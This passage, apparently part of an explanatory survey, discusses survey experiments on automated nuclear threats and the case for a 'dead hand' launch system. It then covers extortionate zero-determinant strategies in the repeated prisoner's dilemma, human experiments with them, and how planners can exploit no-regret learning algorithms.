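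Publishing the design would not have made the commitment credible unless an enemy also believed that the system worked and was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell its opponents privately. A test like the one in 1984 could have served as a demonstration if the Soviet Union had explained it.

### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

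No government is known to have used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats through survey experiments in the United Kingdom, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about a Russian invasion in 2030 of Estonia, a NATO member that the other members have promised to defend. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin is still in power and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

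In one version of the experiment, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that Russia's AI systems will launch a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the second, they also confirm that the automated system is on. Participants therefore have information that a real government would have to work out.

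The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 members of the public between the two versions. Automation raised by 12.3 percentage points the average perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. It also made people less willing to cross the line, with 20 per cent strongly opposed under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported military action, perhaps because of the promise to defend Estonia or because they thought Putin was bluffing.

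Automation also raised by more than 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage people to back down. But a threat gives the other side a reason to comply only if complying reduces the danger. If people believed that automation raised the risk by about 12 points when NATO crossed the line and by about 13 when it didn't, automation gave them no extra reason to comply. Schelling's black box is different because it stops when the other side complies. Participants may have hoped that Putin would switch his system off once NATO had backed down, or they may have become more cautious when they felt less safe.

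The second study, in February 2024, tested about 1,060 members of the public with weaker wording. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statements about who would make the final decision, since a real system might let a person override it. Automation still made the threat seem significantly more credible and an accident more likely. The difference in willingness to cross the red line was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

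For the third study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 UK MPs in October 2024. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Both versions used the weaker wording.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, study 1 | Public, study 2 | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference |
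| Less support for crossing the red line | Yes | Not significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accident seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. An earlier draft of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), gives the average estimates as 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without it.

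Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology was new and nobody could bargain with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God than to risk eternal damnation. An MP who is very unsure about the chance of a catastrophe may prefer the limited loss from backing down. This explanation assumes that MPs dislike uncertainty itself. An MP who cared only about the average outcome would treat a firm estimate of 39 per cent and a vague one the same way.

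The other explanation is political. MPs might find it easier to justify backing down when the threat comes from an unprecedented automated system than when it is an ordinary one they should have foreseen. Automation would then give the follower an excuse to do what it may already have wanted to do.

The survey didn't test either explanation, and the effect is small. Nine per cent of 117 is about ten MPs, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The results from the public are better evidence that automation makes a threat more credible, but the public would not be making the decision. All the participants were also answering a questionnaire rather than responding to a real attack.

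### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States should build its own dead hand. In the version published by Air University, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they say that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI are leaving presidents less time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. The American command system dates from when missiles would have come from deep inside the Soviet Union and taken longer to arrive. An enemy that thought it could strike before the president could respond might be tempted to try.

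Blair describes declassified American studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of ordering a launch. A dead hand would protect against this because retaliation would no longer depend on the leaders' survival. It would do less to solve the problem of willpower, because an attacker already has to fear that any survivors who can retaliate will.

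A dead hand's value depends on whether it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and a dead hand would cut it in half. The system would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would make nuclear war more likely. Nobody can measure either rate this precisely. An attack that a dead hand deters leaves no trace, and there is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate how often the system would launch by mistake.

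Early-warning systems have been wrong before. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors, who might have ordered retaliation. A dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would not have fired on that warning. The system in the Estonian scenario would be much easier to trigger by mistake, because it responds to a report of missiles or aircraft, nuclear or not.

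Requiring the system to detect explosions before it launches doesn't eliminate the danger. RAND researchers listed a false attack warning from Russia's Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that modern machine learning could make errors harder to predict, because its reasoning is less transparent than an older system's fixed rules and it would have almost no real examples to learn from. People may also trust a computer too much to question it, or have no time to do so. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, a bombed city could not recover in the same way.

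Hackers might trigger the system to start a war between two of their enemies, or an enemy might hack the system and disable it before striking first. In the second case, the dead hand would fail in the situation its owner built it for, and an owner who relied on it might have neglected other ways to retaliate.

The threatened country can also rearm. The first study found no significant difference between automated and ordinary nuclear threats in how threatening Russia seemed, or in support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. *Out of the Loop* reports that, in the same study, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly, and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, than a vague warning from Putin did. The explicit threat appears to cause most of this reaction, whether or not a computer would carry it out. Rearming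 also takes years, while a country that makes a threat in a crisis can benefit immediately.

A dead hand is easier to justify as a last defence than as a way of winning disputes, but the same system could do both. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive, but warn that a country could use a similar system to protect a conquest, as in their Estonian scenario. Kahn was confident that nobody would build a doomsday machine partly because he believed both superpowers were fairly content with the world as it was. A government trying to seize territory might judge the risk differently.

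### What governments have promised

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in January 2026 that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had each made some public commitment to human control, but Russia had not.

These are political promises, which a later government can abandon. They also allow extensive automation of the steps before the launch decision, such as detecting attacks or selecting targets. A president with five minutes to act on a computer's warning is still formally in control, but may have little chance to question it.

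In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz propose international agreements to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. A Royal Australian Air Force reading guide reports that researchers are also calling for safeguards and outright bans. Other countries would struggle to verify a ban. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a government could show them a launch room with an officer at every desk and later install software that replaced the officers. For the same reason, a government that had automated its weapons might find it hard to prove this to an enemy.

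## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A threat of nuclear retaliation has failed if anyone has to carry it out. But when two players meet many times, one can carry out small threats and promises in every round, and the other can learn from experience what each move leads to. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

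| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players defect and get 1. In a long game, a player can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Tit for tat, the best-known way of doing this, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It did best in tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and many readers took this as evidence that players benefit from being fair.

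Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who looks only at the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. This relation can be very unfair to the opponent. William Press, a computer scientist, had been searching for stable strategies with a program that kept crashing. He recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that the program relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score, and crashed wherever it didn't. He showed the results to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. They called the rules zero-determinant strategies, after a quantity in their proof that becomes zero.

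### How the rule works

One such rule defects in the first round. After that, it cooperates with probability 9/13 (about 0.692) if both players cooperated in the previous round, 7/13 (about 0.538) if it defected and the opponent cooperated, and 0 if the opponent defected.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Own gain above 1, minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
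| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | −1 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and subtracts the player's last move from its chance of cooperating next. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because a player who switches from defection to cooperation has to switch back before it can do so again. The last column is exactly 13 times the third in every row, so it must also average zero. In the long run, therefore,

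(own average − 1) = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The derivation does not depend on how the opponent chooses its moves, so the relation holds against any opponent, even one with a longer memory or a cleverer algorithm.

This version of the proof follows Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, who found a way to do without determinants. In general, a player picks the four probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals

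α × own payoff + β × opponent's payoff + γ

and the same expression, with average scores in place of payoffs, must then be zero. The only limit is that all four probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1.

If α is zero, the player fixes the opponent's average score. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives the example of a player that cooperates with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.97 after only the opponent defects, 0.02 after only the opponent cooperates, and 0.01 after mutual defection. Any opponent of this player averages 2. A player can set the opponent's average anywhere from 1 to 3 in this way, but cannot set its own.

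The rule in the table is extortionate because the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor. The opponent can still choose how large both gains are.

| How often the opponent cooperates | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
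| Always | 3.727 | 1.909 |

Against full cooperation, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent gets 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, but still does better than by defecting.

The extortioner reacts to every move, but its four probabilities never change, so the opponent has to do all the adapting.

A higher extortion factor raises the extortioner's best score and lowers the opponent's. With a factor of 5, an opponent that always cooperates gets 1.59 and the extortioner gets 3.94. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's score approaches 4.33 and the opponent's approaches 1, and the opponent's reason to cooperate disappears. No commitment can earn more than 4.33 against an opponent that pursues its own payoff, because such an opponent can always get at least 1 by defecting, and 4.33 is the most one player can average while the other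 averages at least 1. By raising the factor, the extortioner can therefore get as close as it likes to the leader's value of the long game.

### Opponents who climb and opponents who refuse

Press and Dyson distinguish between an opponent who only seeks a higher score and one who also reasons about the other player. They simulated the first kind with an opponent who began by always defecting, then made small changes to its four probabilities in the direction that raised its score. Against an extortion factor of 5, this opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

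The extortionate rule trains this opponent by rewarding every small increase in cooperation. A cruder threat would not have worked. Suppose a player promises to cooperate some of the time as long as the opponent always cooperates, and to defect forever after a single defection. An opponent who understood this might comply, but one who began by defecting would gain nothing from cooperating slightly more often.

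However, extortion works only if the opponent judges a whole policy by its long-run average payoff. An opponent who judges each move by that round's payoff alone will always defect. A no-regret learner will also defect in the long run, because defecting every time would have earned more against any fixed sequence of the extortioner's moves. Both players then get about 1 per round.

An opponent who understands the rule faces an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing to cooperate lowers the opponent's payoff by about 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Refusing may be worthwhile if the opponent expects the extortioner to notice and offer better terms.

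Refusing extortion can work only if the extortioner is still paying attention. Press and Dyson advise her to leave her rule in place and go to lunch if her opponent simply adjusts his play to raise his own score. If he can reason about her, they think she should stay and watch for signs of refusal, since she may then have to lower the extortion factor. But if he knows she has gone to lunch, refusing can't influence her and only lowers his own score. She is then like the wife in Schelling's example who announces where she is going to dinner and hangs up.

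### People who were not told they faced a program

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested the rule on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs and earned ten euro cents per point. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer, or how long the game would last.

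Two of the programs were extortionate, one with the factor of 3 described above and one with a milder factor of 1.5. The other two were generous. The strongly generous program cooperated in the first round, always cooperated after the other player did, and otherwise cooperated with probability 0.182 or 0.364, depending on its own last move. This also forces a straight line, but one measured down from 3:

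(3 − own average) = 3 × (3 − opponent's average)

If the person always cooperates, both the person and the generous program get 3. Otherwise, the program's payoff falls below 3 by three times as much as the person's does. For example, a person who always defects gets 2.23, while the program gets 0.69.

The extortionate programs outscored the people they played against but earned less than the generous programs did. They would have earned more than the generous programs if people had cooperated in every round, which would have earned people the most against either kind of program.

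| Program | Program's average score |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 |

Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 per cent with the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

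Against strong extortion, a cooperation rate 10 percentage points lower cost the student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski regard this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the data to see whether the students could have just been slow to learn. Simulated learners who cared only about their own score came to cooperate with both the strongly extortionate program and the strongly generous one. Learners who also cared about fairness did not fully cooperate with the extortionate program. The students behaved more like the second group. Their cooperation rate began at about 31 per cent, and by the last three rounds it had reached 85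 per cent with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the extortionate one.

This doesn't prove that the students knew they were being exploited. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it defected. Someone who plays tit for tat out of habit will reach full cooperation with a generous program and mutual defection with an extortionate one. The habit is therefore a good defence against extortion even for players who haven't worked out what the program is doing.

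### People who knew

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students in China, using only the strong versions of the two rules. They told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Within each half, some games lasted about 60 rounds and others about 500.

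| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told about the program | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Students told about the program | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games where students knew about the program, the extortionate program earned an average of 2.943 per round and the generous one 2.263. Students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68 and 65 per cent of rounds respectively. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. That program's average was slightly below the 3 that each player gets when both cooperate, but it reached 3.127 in the last 60 rounds. The programs' rules imply that students averaged about 1.65 per round over the whole game against the extortionate program and about 2.75 against the generous one.

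Students needed both to know about the program and to have time to learn before they gave in to the extortioner. Those who knew but played only 60 rounds had little chance to discover which policy paid best. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing about it cooperated less and less. Slow learning is a poor explanation for their refusal, since they had as much time to learn as the students who gave in.

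The experiment supports two explanations for why students yielded to the program. People may mind unfair treatment less from a computer than from a person. Or they may refuse unfair treatment to make the other side change, and see no point in doing so against a program that can't. Students learned from the phrase "fixed computer program" both that the opponent was a machine and that it would not adapt. "Fixed opponent" could have meant only that they would keep the same partner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a person using a fixed strategy would have had the same success.

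If people object only to unfairness from other people, they will resist a human extortioner even after she proves that she can't change her policy. If they refuse only when refusing might change the opponent's policy, she will succeed once she has proved this, and people may resist a machine that learns from its opponents more than a fixed one. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by adding a person who visibly hands over control to a fixed rule, and a program that might respond to refusal.

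### Extortion between people

People sometimes give in to human extortioners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had one participant play separate games with two partners at once. In some groups, this central player could replace one of the partners every ten rounds with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 became extortioners by the study's definition, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. Those 13 earned an average of 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1. The other central players with the same power earned 22.1.

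A few partners resisted, but the extortioners soon replaced them, and by the end many of those replaced regretted their early choices. Refusal had worked in the earlier experiment because the program had nobody else to play with. Here the extortioner could find another partner, so refusing hurt mainly the person who refused. This fits the idea that people refuse when it might help. Still, just over half of the central players who could replace their partners chose not to use extortion.

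A side payment can also make an extortioner stubborn. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, offered some participants a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of their partner. Many then adopted something close to extortion and did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in protest. Not counting the bonus, these players earned less than the partners of generous players did in games with no bonus on offer. Like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, the bonus gave the player a reason outside the game not to give way.

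It also helps if the other side can see the policy. In an experiment on a related game, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* compared partners who saw an extortioner's odds of cooperating with partners who saw only the resulting moves. Extortioners who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when their odds were visible. With 500 rounds, people can estimate the odds for themselves, but showing them at the start saves both sides what they would lose in the meantime.

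### Extortioners who meet each other

If two extortioners with a factor of 3 play each other, each must gain three times as much above 1 as the other. Both conditions can hold only if neither gains anything. They defect in the first round and never cooperate after mutual defection, so each gets 1 in every round.

This matters in a population where successful strategies spread, because an extortioner who does well soon plays against copies of itself. In the Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponents adapt only as individuals, whereas evolution happens to populations.

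Adami and Hintze show how a strategy can die out even though it wins every contest. They matched the rule that holds every opponent to an average score of 2 against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. Each row gives a strategy's average score against the opponent at the top of each column.

| | Against the score-fixing rule | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
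|---|---|---|
| Score-fixing rule | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

The score-fixing rule beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 whenever they meet. But it scores only 2 against copies of itself, while win-stay, lose-shift players score 3 against each other. Win-stay, lose-shift took over the population in both the equations and simulations with 1,024 players.

Such a player could escape this trap by recognising its own kind and cooperating with them. In one of Adami and Hintze's examples, a score-fixing strategy with this ability drives out unconditional defectors if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. If its rivals can also recognise and cooperate with each other, it needs more than 69 per cent. Rivals may also learn to imitate the signal it uses for recognition, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

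Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion succeeds only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer in their simulations. In a population of two, only beating the opponent matters. In larger populations, extortioners help cooperation to emerge. They score the same against unconditional defectors as the defectors score against them, so they can spread among defectors by chance. Once extortioners are common, cooperating with them scores higher than defecting, and more cooperative strategies can take over. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) removed extortioners from a simulated population, and average payoffs fell.

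Extortion can last if the extortioners belong to one population and their partners to another, since extortioners then never meet each other. But once their partners always cooperate, extortioners are tempted to always defect, which would earn them 5 a round instead of 3.727 until the partners stopped cooperating. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion lasts only if the extortioners' population changes more slowly than their partners' does. In one simulation where this was true, the extortioners' population took over 90 per cent of the surplus.

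### Players who refuse to bend

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner is fixed and the opponent adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it tries to extort, and called them unbending. The generous program from the experiments is one. If it plays an extortioner with factor χ, both straight-line relations must hold at once, which gives

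extortioner's average = 1 + 4χ / (3χ − 1)

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Generous player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extortioner with a factor above 1 always outscores its opponent, but it earns the most with a factor of 1, where it no longer extorts. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will therefore end up playing fairly.

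The generous player takes a risk by refusing to adapt, because the extortioner's strategy may be fixed too. With an extortion factor of 3, the generous player then gets 1.5 instead of the 1.909 it could have had by giving in, and the extortioner gets 2.5 instead of 3.727. As in chicken, each side would like to be the one that can't change, and both do worse if neither can. But the losses are much smaller than in a crash, so standing firm is less risky.

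Unbending strategies can also influence opponents who are not extortioners. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) considers learners whose choices depend only on the other player's last move, and finds that unbending players lead them towards full cooperation or a generous form of tit for tat. Chen and Fu add that some unbending strategies do this only from certain starting points, and that from others the learner ends up always defecting.

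A player can also resist exploitation while still adapting, if it aims at something other than its own score. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a learning rule that mostly tries to narrow the gap when one player is well ahead, and to raise the total when the scores are close. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs. When one of them used the fairer rule instead, most runs ended in cooperation. In a simulated population, selfish learning won if players judged their learning rule after fewer than about 20 steps, but the fairer rule took over if they waited for about 60. McAvoy and colleagues compared only a few learning rules, so a different one might still exploit the fairer rule.

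Extortion also depends on the payoffs. The straight line multiplies the extortioner's losses as well as its gains, but this hardly matters with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because when only one player cooperates, the pair's total of 5 is still more than the 2 they get from mutual defection. Chen and Fu changed the payoffs to 2, 1, 0 and −3, so that a round in which only one player cooperates is worse for the pair than mutual defection. Both players' averages can then fall below the mutual-defection payoff, and the extortioner's falls further. Win-stay, lose-shift beats every extortioner in this game, and greedier extortioners lose by more.

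*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds that unbending players limit the spread of extortioners in populations where players interact only with their neighbours, however large the extortion factor is. Unbending players and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff when they meet, but unbending players reduce the payoffs of the extortioners who would otherwise exploit those cooperators.

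## Learning algorithms facing an opponent who plans ahead

A player who meets many opponents builds up a record, and through it may convince them as effectively as a binding commitment would. The standard example is a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it stays out, the chain gets 2 and the competitor gets 0. If it opens, the chain can start a price war, in which each loses 1, or share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the competitor 1.

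In the last town, the chain has nothing to gain from a price war, so the competitor opens. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the competitor in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every competitor should open, and the chain should never fight. Game theorists call this conclusion the chain store paradox because it is hard to believe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st competitor should do after the chain has fought the first 100.

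The paradox disappears if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain always fights. A chain that would rather share the market then has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would reveal that it doesn't always fight. Competitors foresee this and stay out until the last few towns. The number of those towns doesn't grow with the length of the game, so a chain with enough branches gets an average payoff of almost 2 per town.

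Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general result for a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and can see all earlier play. If the opponents give some probability, however small, to the player always taking the pure action it would most like to commit to, a patient enough player earns nearly the value of that commitment in every Nash equilibrium.

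In the Up-Down game, suppose opponents initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the leader always plays Down. An opponent plays Left only if it thinks Down is at most 50 per cent likely. If the leader then plays Down, later opponents at least double their estimate of the probability that the leader always plays Down. A probability of 1 in 1,000 can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so at most nine opponents will ever play Left against a leader who keeps playing Down. Over 1,000 rounds, that leader's average payoff is at least 2.98 per round, compared with 2 in the simultaneous game.

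Opponents only have to expect the leader to play Down in the next round. They can still think it is choosing freely, so the leader never has to prove that it is committed. A later version of the theorem covers mixed strategies, so the leader can get close to 3.5 if opponents also think it might be committed to playing Down slightly more than half the time.

Reputation is less reliable when the opponent is also long-lived. An opponent who keeps playing Left sees the leader play Down every round but doesn't learn how the leader would respond to Right, and may never switch for fear of punishment. If both players are building reputations, they may want incompatible ones. Wolitzky describes equilibria in which two equally patient players both do badly even though they want the same outcome.

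A leader can also lose its reputation over time. If opponents observe actions imperfectly, an occasional lapse does little damage, so the leader keeps lapsing until the opponents work out that it isn't committed. By then, a leader who gives less weight to the distant future has already collected most of its gains. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that may end early because of the players' actions, such as when a chain goes bankrupt in its first price wars. This risk can remove the incentive to build a reputation, even for a very patient player.

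### Bully and Godfather

Opponents in these models reason about who they are facing, but many computer programs only adjust to what has worked so far, and they can be easier to lead. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) tested two fixed programs against Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner estimates the payoff of each action, updates its estimates after every round and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In these tests, it chose at random one time in ten to keep exploring.

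The first program, Bully, works out which action would earn it the most if the opponent played a best response, and plays that action every round. The second, Godfather, picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that would give both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and plays its half. If the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather's next action limits the opponent to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule is tit for tat.

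Each match lasted 30,000 rounds. The table gives average payoffs over the last 5,000 against a Q-learner that could remember its own previous action.

| Game | Another such Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In the assurance game, both players get 3 if both cooperate, but cooperating alone earns nothing, so two learners often settle on mutual defection. Bully always cooperates, and a learner facing it soon cooperates too. In chicken, Bully always goes straight and the learner swerves. In the prisoner's dilemma, no single action by Bully can make cooperation worthwhile for the learner, so Bully defects, and only Godfather's threat helps get the learner to cooperate.

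Godfather did much worse against a Q-learner with no memory, averaging 1.39 in the assurance game and 1.38 in the prisoner's dilemma. That learner could not connect a bad round with its own previous move. Littman and Stone point out that a player may therefore benefit from convincing a leader that it is too limited to be worth threatening, like Schelling's child who is crying too loudly to hear a threat.

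Both programs are designed for an opponent that adapts. Two Bullies playing chicken would crash in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would swerve and get 3 each.

### What a steady player can earn from a no-regret learner

Results against particular programs may not carry over to others, so theorists have looked for results that hold for whole classes of learning algorithms. A learner's regret after T rounds is the most it could have earned by repeating one action against the same opposing moves, minus what it actually earned:

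regret = max over y of Σ u_F(x_t, y) − Σ u_F(x_t, y_t)

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a planner who knows both players' payoffs can get as close as it likes to the leader's value per round against a no-regret learner. This holds if each of the learner's actions is worth using in some situation.

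The planner only has to repeat the odds it would have committed to, shifted slightly to break ties. In the Up-Down game, it plays Down 51 per cent of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.51 on average and Left 0.49, so every round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. Because the learner's regret per round must shrink to zero, it ends up playing Right almost always, and the planner earns about 3.49 per round.

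The planner doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm it faces, and it doesn't have to be bound to its policy. The people who led the best-response algorithm in the market experiment were also free to change their output.

This guarantee can fail when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner earns strictly less than its leader's value, where that value is calculated by assuming that the followers respond with a Nash equilibrium between themselves. Learners may settle into other patterns of play, so the planner can guarantee only a value that allows for this.

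### A changing plan that earns more

Against some learners, a planner can earn more than the leader's value by changing what it plays. Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, which means they almost always choose the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The following game is adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the planner's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
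|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the planner gets −2. If the planner commits to Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, but the planner's gains from Bottom and losses from Top cancel out. The most the planner can get by committing is therefore 0.

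Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and the planner plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned by the end of certain rounds.

| Round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds, because Left has the highest total. It then switches to Right, and Middle's total stays below Right's until the game is over. The planner earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 450, an average of 0.9 per round. If the learner's payoff of 0.1 were smaller, the average would be closer to 1.

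The learner has no regret because it earned 0 in total, and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But the planner played Bottom in all 450 rounds when the learner played Right, and playing Middle in those rounds would have earned the learner 450 points. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this mistake because, for each action it uses, no other action would have done noticeably better in the rounds when it used that one.

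Deng and colleagues proved that a planner cannot average more than the leader's value against a no-swap-regret learner in a long game. Across all the rounds in which the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the planner's mix of actions in those rounds. The planner could therefore have committed to the same mix and received the same response, so its average over those rounds can't exceed the leader's value. This holds for each of the learner's actions, and so for the whole game.

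The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions, and to any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. In other games, a learner needs the stronger property to guarantee this limit. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for every algorithm without that property, a planner can earn substantially more than the leader's value in some game.

The planner in the example has a fixed policy, since it could write down its whole sequence of moves in advance and never change it. But the policy works only against an opponent who chooses moves based on past play. An opponent who knew the plan would play Left for 500 rounds and then Middle, leaving the planner with an average of −1. The planner earns more than a steady leader would because it anticipates how its opponent will respond, as did the participant who found a profitable cycle of outputs against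 the best-response algorithm.

A learner can also plan ahead by choosing its algorithm with such opponents in mind. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to find the best no-regret algorithm for a learner who knows only how likely it is to meet each type of planner. With this algorithm, the learner in effect offers each type a pattern of play that suits both sides, and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the planner departs from it. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as standard methods such as multiplicative weights against every planner, and better against some.

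### What the planner has to know

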